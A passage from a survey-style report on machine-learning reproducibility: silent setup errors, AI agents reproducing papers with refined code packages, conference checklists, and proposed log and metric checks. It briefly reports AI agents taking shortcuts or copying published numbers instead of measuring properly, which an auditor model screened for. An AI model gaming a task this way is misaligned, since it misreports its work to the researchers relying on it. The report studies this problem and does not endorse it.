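| Silent wrong setup | The released settings, data, model files or test procedure differ from the paper's, even if every script runs |

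Silent wrong setups were the largest category at all three conferences, with 52–59% of the issues.

Code that runs with the wrong setup without raising an error is worse than code that crashes, because the user may never notice the problem. A crash tells the user that something is wrong and roughly where to look, while a silent error leaves them with a plausible score for a different experiment. If the score is low, the user may blame the method, or a team using the code as a baseline may publish the score as a fair comparison. If the score happens to be close to the published one, people will think the paper has been confirmed.

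Wang and colleagues describe two programs that failed in this way. One was supposed to test a model on 10,000 images from 200 categories, but because of how the files were arranged, it silently labeled every image as the same category. The loss was 8.898 instead of the paper's 2.303. Guessing at random among 200 categories gives a loss of about 5.3, so an alert user might have suspected a problem. The other program skipped any data file it failed to load, so it could load no data at all and still finish without an error and write a normal-looking table of results.

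However, the 52–59% figure overstates how many problems are invisible. The category includes missing model files and undocumented data preparation, which a user can discover before running anything. But the 7,553 problems include only those that somebody noticed, because nobody opens an issue about a wrong setup that goes undetected.

Li and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could predict the complaints by reading the paper and code without running anything. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex program, identified a problem related to a real complaint for 89.7% of the ICLR 2026 papers. It identified exactly the same problem for 59.7% of the papers, but for only 25.4% of the individual issues. False alarms seem to have been rare, since agents given code in which a problem had already been fixed still reported it at most 3.5% of the time.

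The agents were best at finding silent wrong setups, because a reader can spot a missing file or a mismatched script. They did worse on silent wrong numbers, which usually appear only when somebody runs the code.

### Restoring the missing information

If missing information causes many failed reproductions, supplying it should make them succeed. Wang and colleagues tested this directly. They first had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, work through each paper's released code, run the experiments, repair what was broken and record every decision. The result was a refined package with four components:

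- a repaired version of the code
- instructions for installing compatible software and obtaining the data
- a script that launches each experiment and extracts the right number
- a guide that lists every ambiguity, how the agent resolved it and why

The guides for the 36 papers contain 932 entries for ambiguities and unspecified details, about 26 per paper. Fresh AI agents then had 24 hours per paper to try to reproduce the results, using the paper and either the released code or the refined package.

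Each task was to reproduce one number from a paper's main tables. To decide what counted as success, five people ran every experiment on separate servers, starting from the same released code. They could use AI assistants but had to inspect the scripts themselves. They were not allowed to tune the procedure or repeat valid runs to get closer to the published score.

The five scores define a compatibility interval, the range in which a new score counts as a match:

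x̄ ± max(2.78 · s · √(1 + 1/5), 0.01 · |x̄|)

x̄ is the average of the five scores and s is their standard deviation. Under the square root, the 1 allows for random variation in the new run, and the 1/5 for uncertainty about the average. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, instead of the 1.96 used with many reference runs, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The second term sets a minimum margin of 1% either way, so that tiny differences don't count as failures when the five scores are nearly identical.

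HELIX, a method for filling gaps in data recorded over time, shows how the interval works. For one task, the interval for its average error runs from 0.12524 to 0.13448. Its midpoint, x̄, is 0.12986, and it extends 0.00462 to each side. Dividing 0.00462 by 2.78 and by √1.2 gives s = 0.0015.

Working from the released code, Opus 5 rebuilt the network that the paper describes but kept the code's batch size of 32 and learning rate of about 0.00063. The error was 0.15265, far outside the interval. While building the refined package, the agent had found a revision in the code's history that matched the paper's network and used a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.000575. A later attempt with those settings got an error of 0.12986, which was a match.

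That score equals the midpoint of the interval to five decimal places, and the same is true on a second HELIX task. This is surprising for independent runs and may mean that the agent and the five people used some of the same random seeds.

The interval can also be so wide that a flawed replication counts as a match. Suppose five people rerun the bird classifier and get 82.0, 82.0, 83.5, 85.0 and 85.0%. The average is 83.5%, s is 1.5 and the interval extends 4.6 points to each side, so any score from 78.9% to 88.1% counts as a match. A replicator who leaves out the slow start and whose runs average 80.5% would still get a match about 85% of the time.

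Wang and colleagues also used another AI model to check for agents that had copied a published number or measured the wrong thing. A task counted as a success only if the score was in the interval and this auditor found no violation. On the 1,029 tasks, averaged over three rounds, the results were:

| Model | Released code (%) | Refined package (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6 | 90.8 | +23.2 |
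| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3 | 91.6 | +19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5 | 93.3 | +16.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2 | 94.7 | +5.5 |
| Average | 76.4 | 92.6 | +16.2 |

The best model beat the worst by 21.6 points with the released code, but by only 3.9 points with the refined package. Much of the original gap apparently came from how well the models could fill in what the authors had left out.

The refined package's advantage over the released code grows under a stricter interval. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 95% interval with an 80% one, average success fell from 76% to 64% with the released code, but only from 93% to 89% with the refined package. Some of the original matches probably came from agents that had run a slightly different experiment and got results close enough to fall within the wider interval.

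### Sixty instead of fifteen

One of the papers, on a method called Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts, omits an averaging rule. The method learns several formulas and compares them with the correct ones using tree-edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one formula into another. Four formulas give four distances, and the paper does not specify how to combine them into the one number in its table. The released code has no program that calculates the table.

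Working from the released code, Sonnet 5 added up the distances and reported 60, but the rule was to average them, which gives 15. On another task it reported 188 instead of 47. Adding the distances was a reasonable guess, and the agent seems to have done everything else correctly. Still, anyone comparing 60 with the published score would have concluded that the method had failed badly. The refined package included the rule and a program that applied it, and a later attempt got 15.

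Wang and colleagues had agents review why 813 attempts that failed with the released code succeeded with the refined package. They estimate that clearer settings, reporting rules and links between experiments and table entries explain about 35% of these cases. In another 27%, agents took shortcuts with the released code but measured properly with the package. Most of the rest involved ordinary obstacles, such as broken code, incompatible software or missing files. These shares are rough because agents assigned the causes.

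The agents that built the packages could also see the published scores in the papers. They may have recovered some missing rules by noticing which choice reproduced those scores. This would work well for an averaging rule, but it could hide a real problem if a published score was wrong.

### Which parts of the package matter

To find out which components caused the gain, Wang and colleagues removed one at a time, along with any description of it elsewhere in the package. They ran this ablation with Sonnet 5 on 287 tasks from 12 papers:

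| What the agent received | Success (%) | Loss from the full package (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full refined package | 93.0 | |
| Without the launch scripts | 89.9 | 3.1 |
| Without the guide | 89.2 | 3.8 |
| Without the software and data setup | 88.5 | 4.5 |
| Without the repaired code | 87.8 | 5.2 |
| Files left over from an earlier attempt | 81.2 | 11.8 |
| Released code only | 73.9 | 19.1 |

All four components seem to help. Their order of importance is less certain, since one task is worth 0.35 points and Wang and colleagues ran each version only once. The losses from removing each one add up to 16.6 points, less than the full gain of 19.1, probably because an agent can use the remaining components to rebuild part of the missing one.

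The leftover files came from a separate attempt by Opus 5 and included the code, scripts and logs but no results or guide. They added 7.3 points, so simply keeping the files from a working attempt is useful. The organized package added another 11.8 points.

Building a package took about $140 of AI use per paper, a modest cost for a paper that many people will use, though that excludes the GPUs. At the savings Wang and colleagues measured, a package pays for itself after 8 to 13 reproductions by one of the Claude models. With Gemini 3.8 Flash it would take about 77, because that model is so cheap to run that the package saves little money.

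A refined package can also make things worse. In 136 cases, an agent succeeded with the released code but failed with the package, often because it ran out of time or got an incompatible number. Some packages may also contain a wrong setting that every later agent inherits. One paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but its code uses 0.001. Wang and colleagues' rule is to follow the paper and flag the conflict. If the paper's results came from the released code, however, the package will have the wrong learning rate.

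### Results that no one could match

The 92.6% success rate is not an estimate of how many published results people can reproduce. Wang and colleagues started with 1,463 tasks and kept only the 1,029 for which the published score fell within the compatibility interval. They excluded the other 434:

| Reason for exclusion | Tasks | Share of all 1,463 |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment ran, but the published score was outside the interval | 183 | 12.5% |
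| Missing files, incompatible software or defects in the code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Too much computing power, or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

The exclusions make sense for the study's purpose, since nobody can measure whether a package restores a result that five people could not obtain. But if all 434 exclusions counted as failures, the success rates would be about 54% with the released code and 65% with the refined package.

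The 183 mismatches are the most relevant to undisclosed tricks. In these cases, people ran the released code, followed the paper and still did not get the published number. A trick missing from both the paper and the code, such as the bird team's ten crops of each test photograph, would have this effect. So would a typing error in a table or a lucky run presented as typical, and it's impossible to tell from the code which of these happened.

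ReproBridge also tests only each paper's own method, not the baselines or separate ablations. An agent could therefore reproduce every tested score without finding out that the authors had barely tuned the baselines.

Some facts about an experiment are not in any code. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviews 113 methods for controlling robot hands and compares the released reward functions with the papers. Almost every paper defines success, but Abuelsamen found the number of trials behind a reported success rate in only 70. If the trials took place on a physical robot, this number cannot be recovered from the training code.

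### Can sharing code delay understanding?

In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022), Farris and Raff, the researcher who tried to reproduce 255 papers, argue that sharing code can do harm. The paper starts from the premise that if people can get a result only with the original code, and never by writing their own, nobody really understands why the method works.

They then consider what happens when authors don't release code. Other researchers have to rebuild the method from the paper. If they succeed, this confirms that the description is right. If they fail, they don't use the method or they press the authors for a better explanation. Released code removes this pressure because people can use the method without understanding it.

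Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, an influential 2013 method that turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Its authors released the code, and researchers studied the method by running that code or translating it into other programming languages. As far as Raff and Farris knew in 2022, nobody had reproduced the method independently. Nobody publicly documented until 2019 that the code performs different steps from those the paper describes. Raff and Farris think the field would have been better off if the authors had never released the code, because failed attempts to reproduce the method would have forced them to correct the paper much sooner.

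Their other example is the Adam optimizer. Many people have reimplemented it because it is so simple, but neither the paper nor the code explains where its default settings came from. Researchers later found that changing how Adam handles two details could improve results a lot. One was the small constant that PPO's code sets far above PyTorch's default. Meanwhile, subfields adjusted the defaults for their own networks, which made later papers harder to reproduce.

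Raff and Farris also see a moral hazard, where people become careless because they are protected from the consequences. Authors who release code can leave awkward details out of the paper. Reviewers can run the code, see that it works and never check whether it does what the paper describes. Readers can look at the code themselves, but Raff and Farris argue that understanding a program takes more effort than understanding good prose, and a different kind of thinking.

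They concede that code is valuable, that it helps good methods spread faster, and that withholding it is not usually better. They call their article an opinion piece and admit that they don't know how to design a good experiment to test the claim.

The word2vec example can also support releasing code. People found the conflict between the paper and the code because the code was public. Without it, the paper's description would still have been wrong, and people who failed to reproduce the method might have blamed themselves. Pressing authors for details works only if they respond, and Raff got no reply about 24 of the 50 papers whose authors he emailed. The Adam example shows that released code is not enough, but withholding it would not have made anyone explain the default settings.

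The history of DeepSeek-R1 is closer to the experiment that Raff and Farris wanted. Without DeepSeek's training code, other groups had to rebuild the method, and they improved GRPO and found evidence of a bias in its formula, much as Raff and Farris would predict. But they still don't know what DeepSeek did. By contrast, Engstrom and colleagues could measure what PPO's unreported details contributed because OpenAI's code was public.

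AI agents have also reduced the effort needed to check released code. Reading an unfamiliar program is still hard for a person, but AuditOwl went through 87 repositories, and people could check its findings quickly because each one cited specific places in the paper and the code. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that conferences review the code first. An AI system controlled by the conference would run the experiments, examine the code and link each claim to its evidence. Human reviewers would make the final decision based on its output.

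The moral hazard is harder to address, because a successful run can make a wrong explanation look well supported. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a conference where agents ran the authors' code and people compared the plots with the published figures. Every plot from a successful run within its computing budget matched well. A match is good evidence that the code produced the figure. But PPO would probably have passed the same test in 2017, three years before Engstrom and colleagues showed that most of its gain came from details other than its new formula.

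## Reproducibility checklists and what they changed

Rerunning the authors' code can confirm a result without showing what caused it. Since 2019, most of the main machine-learning conferences have used reproducibility checklists to ask authors for the missing information before accepting their papers.

### What the forms ask for

NeurIPS tried out a checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers and made it compulsory for all submissions in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, the organizers' report on that year, reprints the form. Authors mark each of its 17 items "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and two items directly address hidden tuning and selection. One is "The exact number of evaluation runs", and the other covers "The range of hyper-parameters considered", how the authors picked the best settings, and every setting they used.

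NeurIPS (2021) then introduced a broader Paper Checklist, which borrows from the 2019 form and from guidelines on ethics and data documentation. In the 2026 version, authors answer 16 questions and justify each answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the form, shows the answers to reviewers and publishes them with accepted papers. A "no" is generally acceptable if the authors give a good reason. Five of the questions concern undisclosed tricks:

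| Item | What authors have to answer |
|---|---|
| 4. Reproducibility | Does the paper disclose "all the information needed to reproduce the main experimental results", as far as it affects the main claims? |
| 5. Data and code | Are the data and code open, with sufficient instructions? |
| 6. Settings | Does the paper give "all the training and test details" that are "necessary to understand the results", including how the authors chose the hyperparameters? |
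| 7. Statistics | Does the paper report error bars or similar information? |
| 8. Computing | Does the paper state the computing resources needed for each experiment? |

The language-processing conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adopted their own checklist in 2020. It grew out of the paper in which Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting expected scores instead of a single maximum. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) lists the exact wording at four conferences. Authors had to say whether they reported the "Number of hyperparameter search trials" and the "Bounds for each hyperparameter", which is more than NeurIPS now asks about tuning.

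The wording of the checklists soon loosened. One item on the EMNLP 2020 checklist covered the expected-score curve or a similar measure. A year later, EMNLP's organizers accepted any summary statistics, and the organizers of NAACL 2021 dropped the item on search trials. On NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, a link to the code was only "recommended" for the final version. ACL Rolling Review, the ACL's shared reviewing system, now uses a checklist taken largely from the 2021 NeurIPS form.

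Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, compared the first forms at five conferences, including AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI in general:

| Covered by the form | NeurIPS 2019 | AAAI 2021 | IJCAI 2021 | ICLR 2022 (optional) | ICML 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
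| How the data was split | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software versions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Experiment setup | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pseudocode | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

ICLR only invites authors to write a short reproducibility statement. IJCAI has a long form but, according to Magnusson and colleagues, did not collect the answers, so its organizers could not tell whether authors had filled it in.

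REFORMS is a checklist for scientists in other fields who use machine learning. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes it as more comprehensive than any earlier checklist. Nineteen researchers from computer science, social science and biomedicine agreed on its 32 items. The items cover evaluation design, uncertainty reporting, and data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training and inflates the score.

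### Would the current form have caught the tricks?

Suppose researchers had filled in the 2026 NeurIPS form for four cases from earlier sections: PPO's code-level details, the five techniques in DAPO, a baseline that got less tuning than the new method, and a score that is the best of several runs. DAPO's designers disclosed their techniques, so for that row imagine a team that used them without disclosing them.

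| Choice | Relevant items | Would the form have required disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO: value-function clipping | 4 | Yes, because it changes the algorithm |
| PPO: initialization, learning-rate annealing, tanh, gradient clipping | 6 | Yes, if the authors thought them necessary to understand the results |
| PPO: scaling and clipping rewards, normalizing and clipping observations | 4, 6 | Yes, on the same condition, though no item names these steps |
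| DAPO: higher upper clip, punishment for long responses | 4, 6 | Yes, on the same condition |
| DAPO: overlong filtering, token-level loss, dynamic sampling | 4 | Yes, unless the team released the model instead |
| Baseline tuned less than the new method | 5, 6, 8 | Partly: how the authors chose settings, but not how many they tried for each method |
| Best of N runs | 7, 8 | Partly: error bars, but not the number of runs |

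In principle, the form covers everything PPO's designers left out, but the answers depend on their judgment of what matters. They thought the clipping formula explained PPO's results, so they could honestly have answered "yes" to items 4 and 6 without mentioning reward scaling. Item 5 would not have helped either, since OpenAI had already released the code. The form works better for an author who knows about a trick but would have left it out for lack of space, since neither the checklist nor the appendices count toward the nine-page limit.

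The DAPO rows illustrate a loophole in the checklist for companies. Under the guidelines for item 4, a team whose contribution is a new model can either let others use the model or give them a way to rebuild it. A company in DeepSeek's position could therefore satisfy item 4 by releasing the trained model without explaining how to reproduce it. Item 6 would still apply, but the company could answer "no" and cite trade secrets.

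The form is weakest on tuning and the selection of runs. The bird team, which tried 200 settings for its own method and ran the baseline with its defaults, could truthfully write that it chose its settings on the validation set. NeurIPS also asks for scripts for the baselines, but a script with the final settings doesn't show how much tuning was done. If the same team published the best of ten runs, it could calculate error bars by resampling the test photographs and answer "yes" to item 7. Those error bars would correctly measure the variation due to the choice of test photographs but leave out the advantage of picking the best run.

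Item 8 comes closest to closing this gap. Under its guidelines, authors should estimate their total compute and disclose whether the project needed more than the reported experiments, for example because of failed runs. A reader who learns that a project used fifty times the compute of its published experiments will suspect a long search, but can't tell from the total which method benefited.

The short 2019 form was stricter on these two tricks than the current 2026 form, which does not mention the range of hyperparameters or the number of runs. A conference could restore both questions in two lines, and an author could answer them in a minute.

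### The first year at NeurIPS

The 2019 organizers published the checklist answers for all 6,743 submissions. Authors said they had clearly described their model or algorithm in 97% of submissions and defined their measures in 87%. For 36%, they marked error bars as "not applicable". Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of those marked "not applicable" must have included experiments. Their authors may have run each experiment once, in which case "no" would have been the accurate answer.

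NeurIPS introduced the checklist together with a new policy that expected but did not require code for accepted papers with new algorithms. The share of accepted papers with code rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4%. It's impossible to separate the effects of the policy and the checklist, and some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. ICML, which had no checklist, reached 67% in the same year after encouraging authors to submit code.

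Under the policy, NeurIPS also accepted rewritten code in place of the code that produced the published results. Authors who rewrite their code from the paper's description of the method can easily leave out a step they never thought worth describing, in which case the released code will match the description but won't reproduce the published score.

The organizers also surveyed reviewers, and only 34% found the checklist answers useful for evaluating a paper. Reviewers were more interested in code. They reported that authors had provided it in 5,298 reviews, that they had looked at it in 2,255, and that it had helped in 1,315. They wished they had it in another 3,881. Submissions with more "yes" answers tended to do better on many items, but the organizers warned that topic or reviewers' expectations could explain this. They said they did not yet have conclusive evidence of any effect on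 the quality of papers.

### 10,405 forms from language-processing conferences

Magnusson and colleagues analyzed 10,405 completed checklists from EMNLP 2020, EMNLP 2021, NAACL 2021 and ACL 2021, excluding submissions that were withdrawn or rejected without review. Authors answered "yes" to 62.7% of the items.

To see whether the checklist had changed reporting, a later study compared authors' checklist answers with the 50 papers from EMNLP 2018 that Dodge and colleagues had checked by hand. Reporting was higher on 8 of the 10 items that both studies covered. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the earlier figures come from researchers reading the papers and the later ones from authors describing their own work. Part of the increase could come from authors being optimistic about their own papers.

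There is some evidence of how large that optimism is from NeurIPS 2019, where authors claimed to have provided code with 38.8% of submissions but reviewers confirmed it for only 27.7%. In the language-processing forms, authors claimed code for 45.9%. If they overstated it by the same proportion, the real figure would be about 33%, though the two groups of authors may differ and a reviewer can overlook a link.

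In 664 submissions, or about 6%, the authors answered "yes" to every item on the checklist, even though few papers could truthfully do so. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors were clicking through the form as fast as possible. Acceptance rates generally rose with the number of "yes" answers, but the rate for these papers was 3 to 10 percentage points below their conference's average, which suggests that reviewers judged the papers and not the answers.

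Even by authors' own account, fewer than half of the submissions reported the number of search trials, one of the items that matter most for tuning. The figure was 10% in the hand-checked papers from 2018, so reporting may have improved, but a reader in 2021 still usually had no way to compare how hard authors had tuned each method. Code and average running time were also each reported in fewer than half of the submissions.

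Reporting hardly changed from one conference to the next. Apart from two anomalies caused by changes to the form, the average difference between conferences was at most 2.2 points. Magnusson and colleagues took this as a sign that reporting had stalled after an early improvement, though four conferences in about a year are too few to show a trend.

The reviewers were more positive than those at NeurIPS, with 59.9% calling the checklist "somewhat useful" and 17.0% "very useful". However, NeurIPS reviewers could also answer that they had not read the checklist, which lowers the NeurIPS figure. NeurIPS still asks little of reviewers, telling them in its 2025 guidelines to "feel free" to use the checklist.

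### Before and after

Both of these studies lack good data from before the checklists. To address this, Coakley and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 56,800 main-track papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. For each of the 52,328 papers with experiments, the model recorded whether the text contained the seven kinds of information in the table of first forms above. The researchers checked 160 random papers by hand and found that the model was accurate on most items and weakest on the experiment setup, where it was right 80% of the time.

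Reporting improved over the decade. The share of papers that linked to code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share that used open datasets rose from 68% to 91%. The share that reported at least five of the seven kinds of information rose from 8% to 43%.

Much of this happened before any conference had a checklist. To measure the change in pace, Coakley and colleagues fitted one straight line to the yearly percentages before each conference's checklist and another to those after it. The slope of a line is the average change in percentage points per year. If the checklist sped up reporting, the second line should be steeper. At NeurIPS, the slopes were:

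| Information in the paper | 2014–2018 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | +5.04 | +4.91 |
| Open datasets | +2.77 | +1.60 |
| How the data was split | +0.28 | +2.10 |
| Hardware | +0.81 | +11.74 |
| Software versions | 0.00 | +1.64 |
| Experiment setup | −0.80 | +3.06 |
| Pseudocode | −0.94 | +0.59 |

Code sharing grew by about five percentage points a year both before and after the checklist was introduced. Hardware reporting grew by less than one point a year before the checklist and by almost twelve after it.

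Across the five conferences there are 35 such pairs of slopes, and the second slope was steeper in only 15. If steeper and shallower were equally likely, 15 or more would be steeper 84% of the time, so Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that checklists sped up reporting in general. The second slope was steeper in 12 of the 26 pairs (46%) involving information that the conference's form covered, compared with 3 of the other 9 (33%). This difference is in the direction expected if checklists helped, but it is far too small to mean much.

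Does this show that checklists don't work? Not really, because comparing slopes can miss a real effect in several ways:

- **A jump.** Suppose 20, 22 and 24% of papers report something in the three years before a checklist, and 34, 36 and 38% in the three years after. The checklist may have added eight points at once, but both slopes are exactly 2.
- **A ceiling.** With open datasets already at 91%, the line has to flatten, whatever the form does.
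- **Short periods.** ICML's second slope covers only 2023 and 2024, so a single unusual year decides it.
- **Equal weights.** The coin-toss test counts a rise from 0.81 to 11.74 the same as a rise from −0.38 to −0.01.
- **Spillover.** A team that learns to report its hardware for NeurIPS will probably leave that paragraph in when it submits its next paper to ICLR.

The slopes can also make the checklist appear to have an effect when it has none. NeurIPS introduced its code policy in the same year as the checklist, and, as Coakley and colleagues acknowledge, authors who dislike forms can submit elsewhere. A better test would give the checklist to a random half of a conference's authors, but none of these studies had such a comparison.

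Hardware reporting is the best evidence that checklists had a real effect. Its growth rate rose at all five conferences, and most at NeurIPS and ICML, whose checklists both include hardware. At ICLR, whose optional statement doesn't cover hardware, the rate rose only slightly, from 1.62 to 2.17. But the rise was also small at AAAI and IJCAI, and models that need expensive hardware became more common over the same years, which gave authors another reason to describe it.

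Hardware is also easy to report. Authors know which processors they used, can name them in a sentence, and don't make their method look worse by doing so. Reporting how many settings they tried for a baseline may well make it look worse. So even if the checklist caused the whole rise in hardware reporting, a similar item on baselines might not work as well.

Companies may have responded to the checklists partly by keeping some papers out of conferences. Until 2017, purely academic papers usually reported more than papers with a company author, but from 2018 this reversed. The share of papers with company authors has fallen from its peak between 2018 and 2021. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the company papers that still reach conferences may be the ones that contain nothing the companies want to protect.

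### Where the estimate of 64% comes from

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers whose results can be reproduced rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They did not reproduce any papers. They took the success rates from Gundersen's replication study, 86% with code and data and 33% with data alone, and applied them to each year's papers:

estimate = 0.86 × (share with code and open data) + 0.33 × (share with open data only)

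2014: 0.86 × 11% + 0.33 × 57% = 28%

2024: 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% = 64%

Papers with private data add nothing to the total, so the formula in effect treats them as failures.

Gundersen's two rates come from only 22 papers in total. If one more of the seven papers with code and data had failed, their rate would be 71% instead of 86%, and the 2024 estimate would fall from 64% to 55%. Moving both rates from the bottom to the top of their 95% confidence intervals raises the 2024 estimate from about 35% to about 78%, and the 2014 estimate from about 14% to about 44%. The estimate rises between 2014 and 2024 as long as papers with code have the higher rate, so the increase is more reliable than either year's estimate.

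The formula also assumes that a 2024 paper with a link to code is as easy to reproduce as the seven papers whose code Gundersen's team ran. Coakley's model recorded only that a paper mentioned a link. It could not open the link, so partial code counted the same as complete code. The researchers call the estimate highly uncertain and say they found no better data for the whole field.

### Did code sharing fall in 2025?

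Hicsonmez and colleagues studied the code links in 55,377 papers accepted from 2021 to 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer-vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. Their program extracted the web addresses from each paper, and a small language model picked the one most likely to lead to the paper's code. The program then tried to download the code, and the model checked whether it included training or test programs.

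At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together, the program could download training or test code for 49% of the 2024 papers, compared with 69% that had a link in Coakley's study. The samples differ, since Coakley's includes AAAI and IJCAI and leaves out theoretical papers. But many links did not work, and about a fifth of the repositories that the program did download contained neither training nor test code. Some held only a short description of the project.

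Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences. Dividing the counts in their appendix by the number of papers gives a more mixed picture. (ICCV takes place every two years, so its earlier figures are from 2023. The others are from 2024.)

| Conference | Training or test code, earlier (%) | 2025 (%) | Training code, earlier (%) | 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46 | 44 | 43 | 39 |
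| ICCV | 48 | 41 | 46 | 35 |
| ICLR | 53 | 53 | 49 | 47 |
| ICML | 44 | 44 | 41 | 39 |
| NeurIPS | 51 | 49 | 47 | 36 |

The share of papers with any code fell clearly only at ICCV, but training code became less common everywhere. Training code matters most here because reward scaling, warmup and most of the other tricks in earlier sections happen during training. A reader who gets only the test code and a trained model can confirm the score without finding the tricks.

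The drop in training code at NeurIPS may be partly a measurement error caused by the checklist. The program found 684 NeurIPS papers without a web address in 2023 but only 2 in 2024. This is probably because authors now include the completed checklist, which links to NeurIPS's own policies, in the same file as the paper. In 2025, the model identified a supposed code link in 96% of the NeurIPS papers, and the number of links that the program could not download rose from 858 to 2,067. If the model sometimes chose a link from the checklist over the real one, the study undercounts code at NeurIPS.

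Researchers had also had the least time to release the code promised in the newest papers. Hicsonmez and colleagues complain that it is easy to find repositories still marked "code coming soon" after a year, so some of the missing code will never appear. But some will, and a count in a year or two would show how much of the decline was due to delay.

Coakley's data ends in 2024, so it can't confirm or rule out a fall in 2025. The two studies partly agree for the years they both cover. At ICLR, Coakley and colleagues found no growth in code links from 2022 to 2024, and the share of papers with downloadable code rose only from 52% to 53%. Code sharing there had apparently stopped growing well before 2025, even though the conference started encouraging reproducibility statements in 2022.

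Authors have a selfish reason to share their code, since papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, and authors may be more willing to release code for their stronger papers.

### A language model that reads the answers

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 of an assistant that compared authors' checklist answers with their papers. Authors volunteered 234 papers. In a survey afterwards, over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate (20 of 52) or too strict (14 of 52).

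These results are promising for honest omissions. A reminder before the deadline would help an author who answers "yes" to the item on error bars but has forgotten to include them. But the authors had volunteered, so they probably cared more about the checklist than most, and some who said they would revise their papers may not have done so. Goldberg and colleagues saw signs that some submissions improved, but they could not be certain that the assistant was the cause.

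The assistant is also easy to fool in principle, because it reads only what the authors wrote. Keita and Homan point out that it can check whether a paper claims to report error bars but not whether they come from real runs. An author could pass its check by inventing a justification. The assistant could also miss an honest mistake. If PPO's designers had answered "yes" to item 6, it would have found a table of hyperparameters in the paper but could not have detected that reward scaling was missing.

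## Checking results instead of trusting the form

A form contains only what authors write about their experiments. To check the results, someone has to examine records such as logs, predictions and code, or rerun the experiments. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and some conferences and journals already use a few of them.

### Logs and predictions

Hicsonmez and colleagues assume that conferences won't force authors to release their code. They propose two less demanding checks, which cover only the experiments behind a paper's main claims.

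In the log check, authors submit the log that most training software keeps anyway, and reviewers compare it with the paper. The log includes the dataset size, the training settings, the loss over time and the final score. Suppose the bird team writes that it went through its 6,000 training photographs 30 times in batches of 100, which takes 1,800 steps. If the log has 3,000 steps, the team probably trained on all 10,000 photographs, including the test set.

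In the metric check, authors submit the model's predictions, the correct answers and the program that calculates the score, ideally in an online notebook that needs no installation. One reviewer runs the program and compares the score with the one in the paper. This would catch a bug in the calculation, a wrong number in a table, or difficult photographs left out of the test set.

Five experienced reviewers tried the metric check. It took them about 5 minutes for a short script and 45 to 60 minutes for a longer one with its own metric. At NeurIPS, a reviewer handles four to six papers and a paper gets four or five reviewers, so if each paper were checked once, each reviewer would have to check about one. But the scripts were the researchers' own examples, and ordinary authors may submit messier ones.

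Reviewers would rate both checks, the organizers would settle on a final rating, and the conference website would show it next to the paper:

| Indicator | Possible ratings |
|---|---|
| Experiment logs | Consistent with the paper, inconclusive, inconsistent, unavailable |
| Checked metrics | Similar enough, questionably different, definitely different, unavailable |
| Software | Link to a repository, proprietary, unmaintained |

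Later papers could then separate checked from unchecked results in their comparison tables. Hicsonmez and colleagues hope this would weaken what they call "toxic" papers, whose irreproducible record scores make it hard to publish better-documented methods that score lower.

Authors can forge logs and predictions, which is easy with AI. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the checks mainly to catch careless mistakes. They also point out that an author caught forging them could hardly blame carelessness.

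A more serious gap is that an honest predictions file can pass the check without revealing a trick. If the bird team averaged its answers over ten crops without saying so, its predictions would still give exactly the published score. The proposal also lets authors skip the checks, with a justification, for private data, very large files and benchmarks whose answers are hidden on a server. Hicsonmez and colleagues say they have seen undisclosed extras produce record scores on hidden-answer benchmarks.

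Reviewers may also ignore the material. As area chairs overseeing reviews for a group of papers, Hicsonmez and colleagues received code with 16 of 74 submissions, but only two of the 48 reviews of those 16 mentioned it. A compulsory rating might help, but no conference has tried it. CVPR 2026 came closest by letting authors upload their logs, but only to document computing use. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026), the CVPR form requires hardware details and makes papers eligible for transparency awards.

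### Signed records of a run

Keita and Homan want to make it impossible for authors to change their numbers after an experiment. They borrow the term "nonrepudiation" from computer security, where it means that somebody cannot later deny having sent a message. Their program, K-Veritas, works as follows:

1. The author types a short command in front of the usual training command. The training code stays the same.
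2. During the run, K-Veritas saves everything the training program prints and measures the use of the processor, memory and graphics card every second. It also records the code files before and after the run.
3. When the run ends, K-Veritas turns the whole record into a digest, a string of 64 characters. Changing a single character of the record would produce a different digest.
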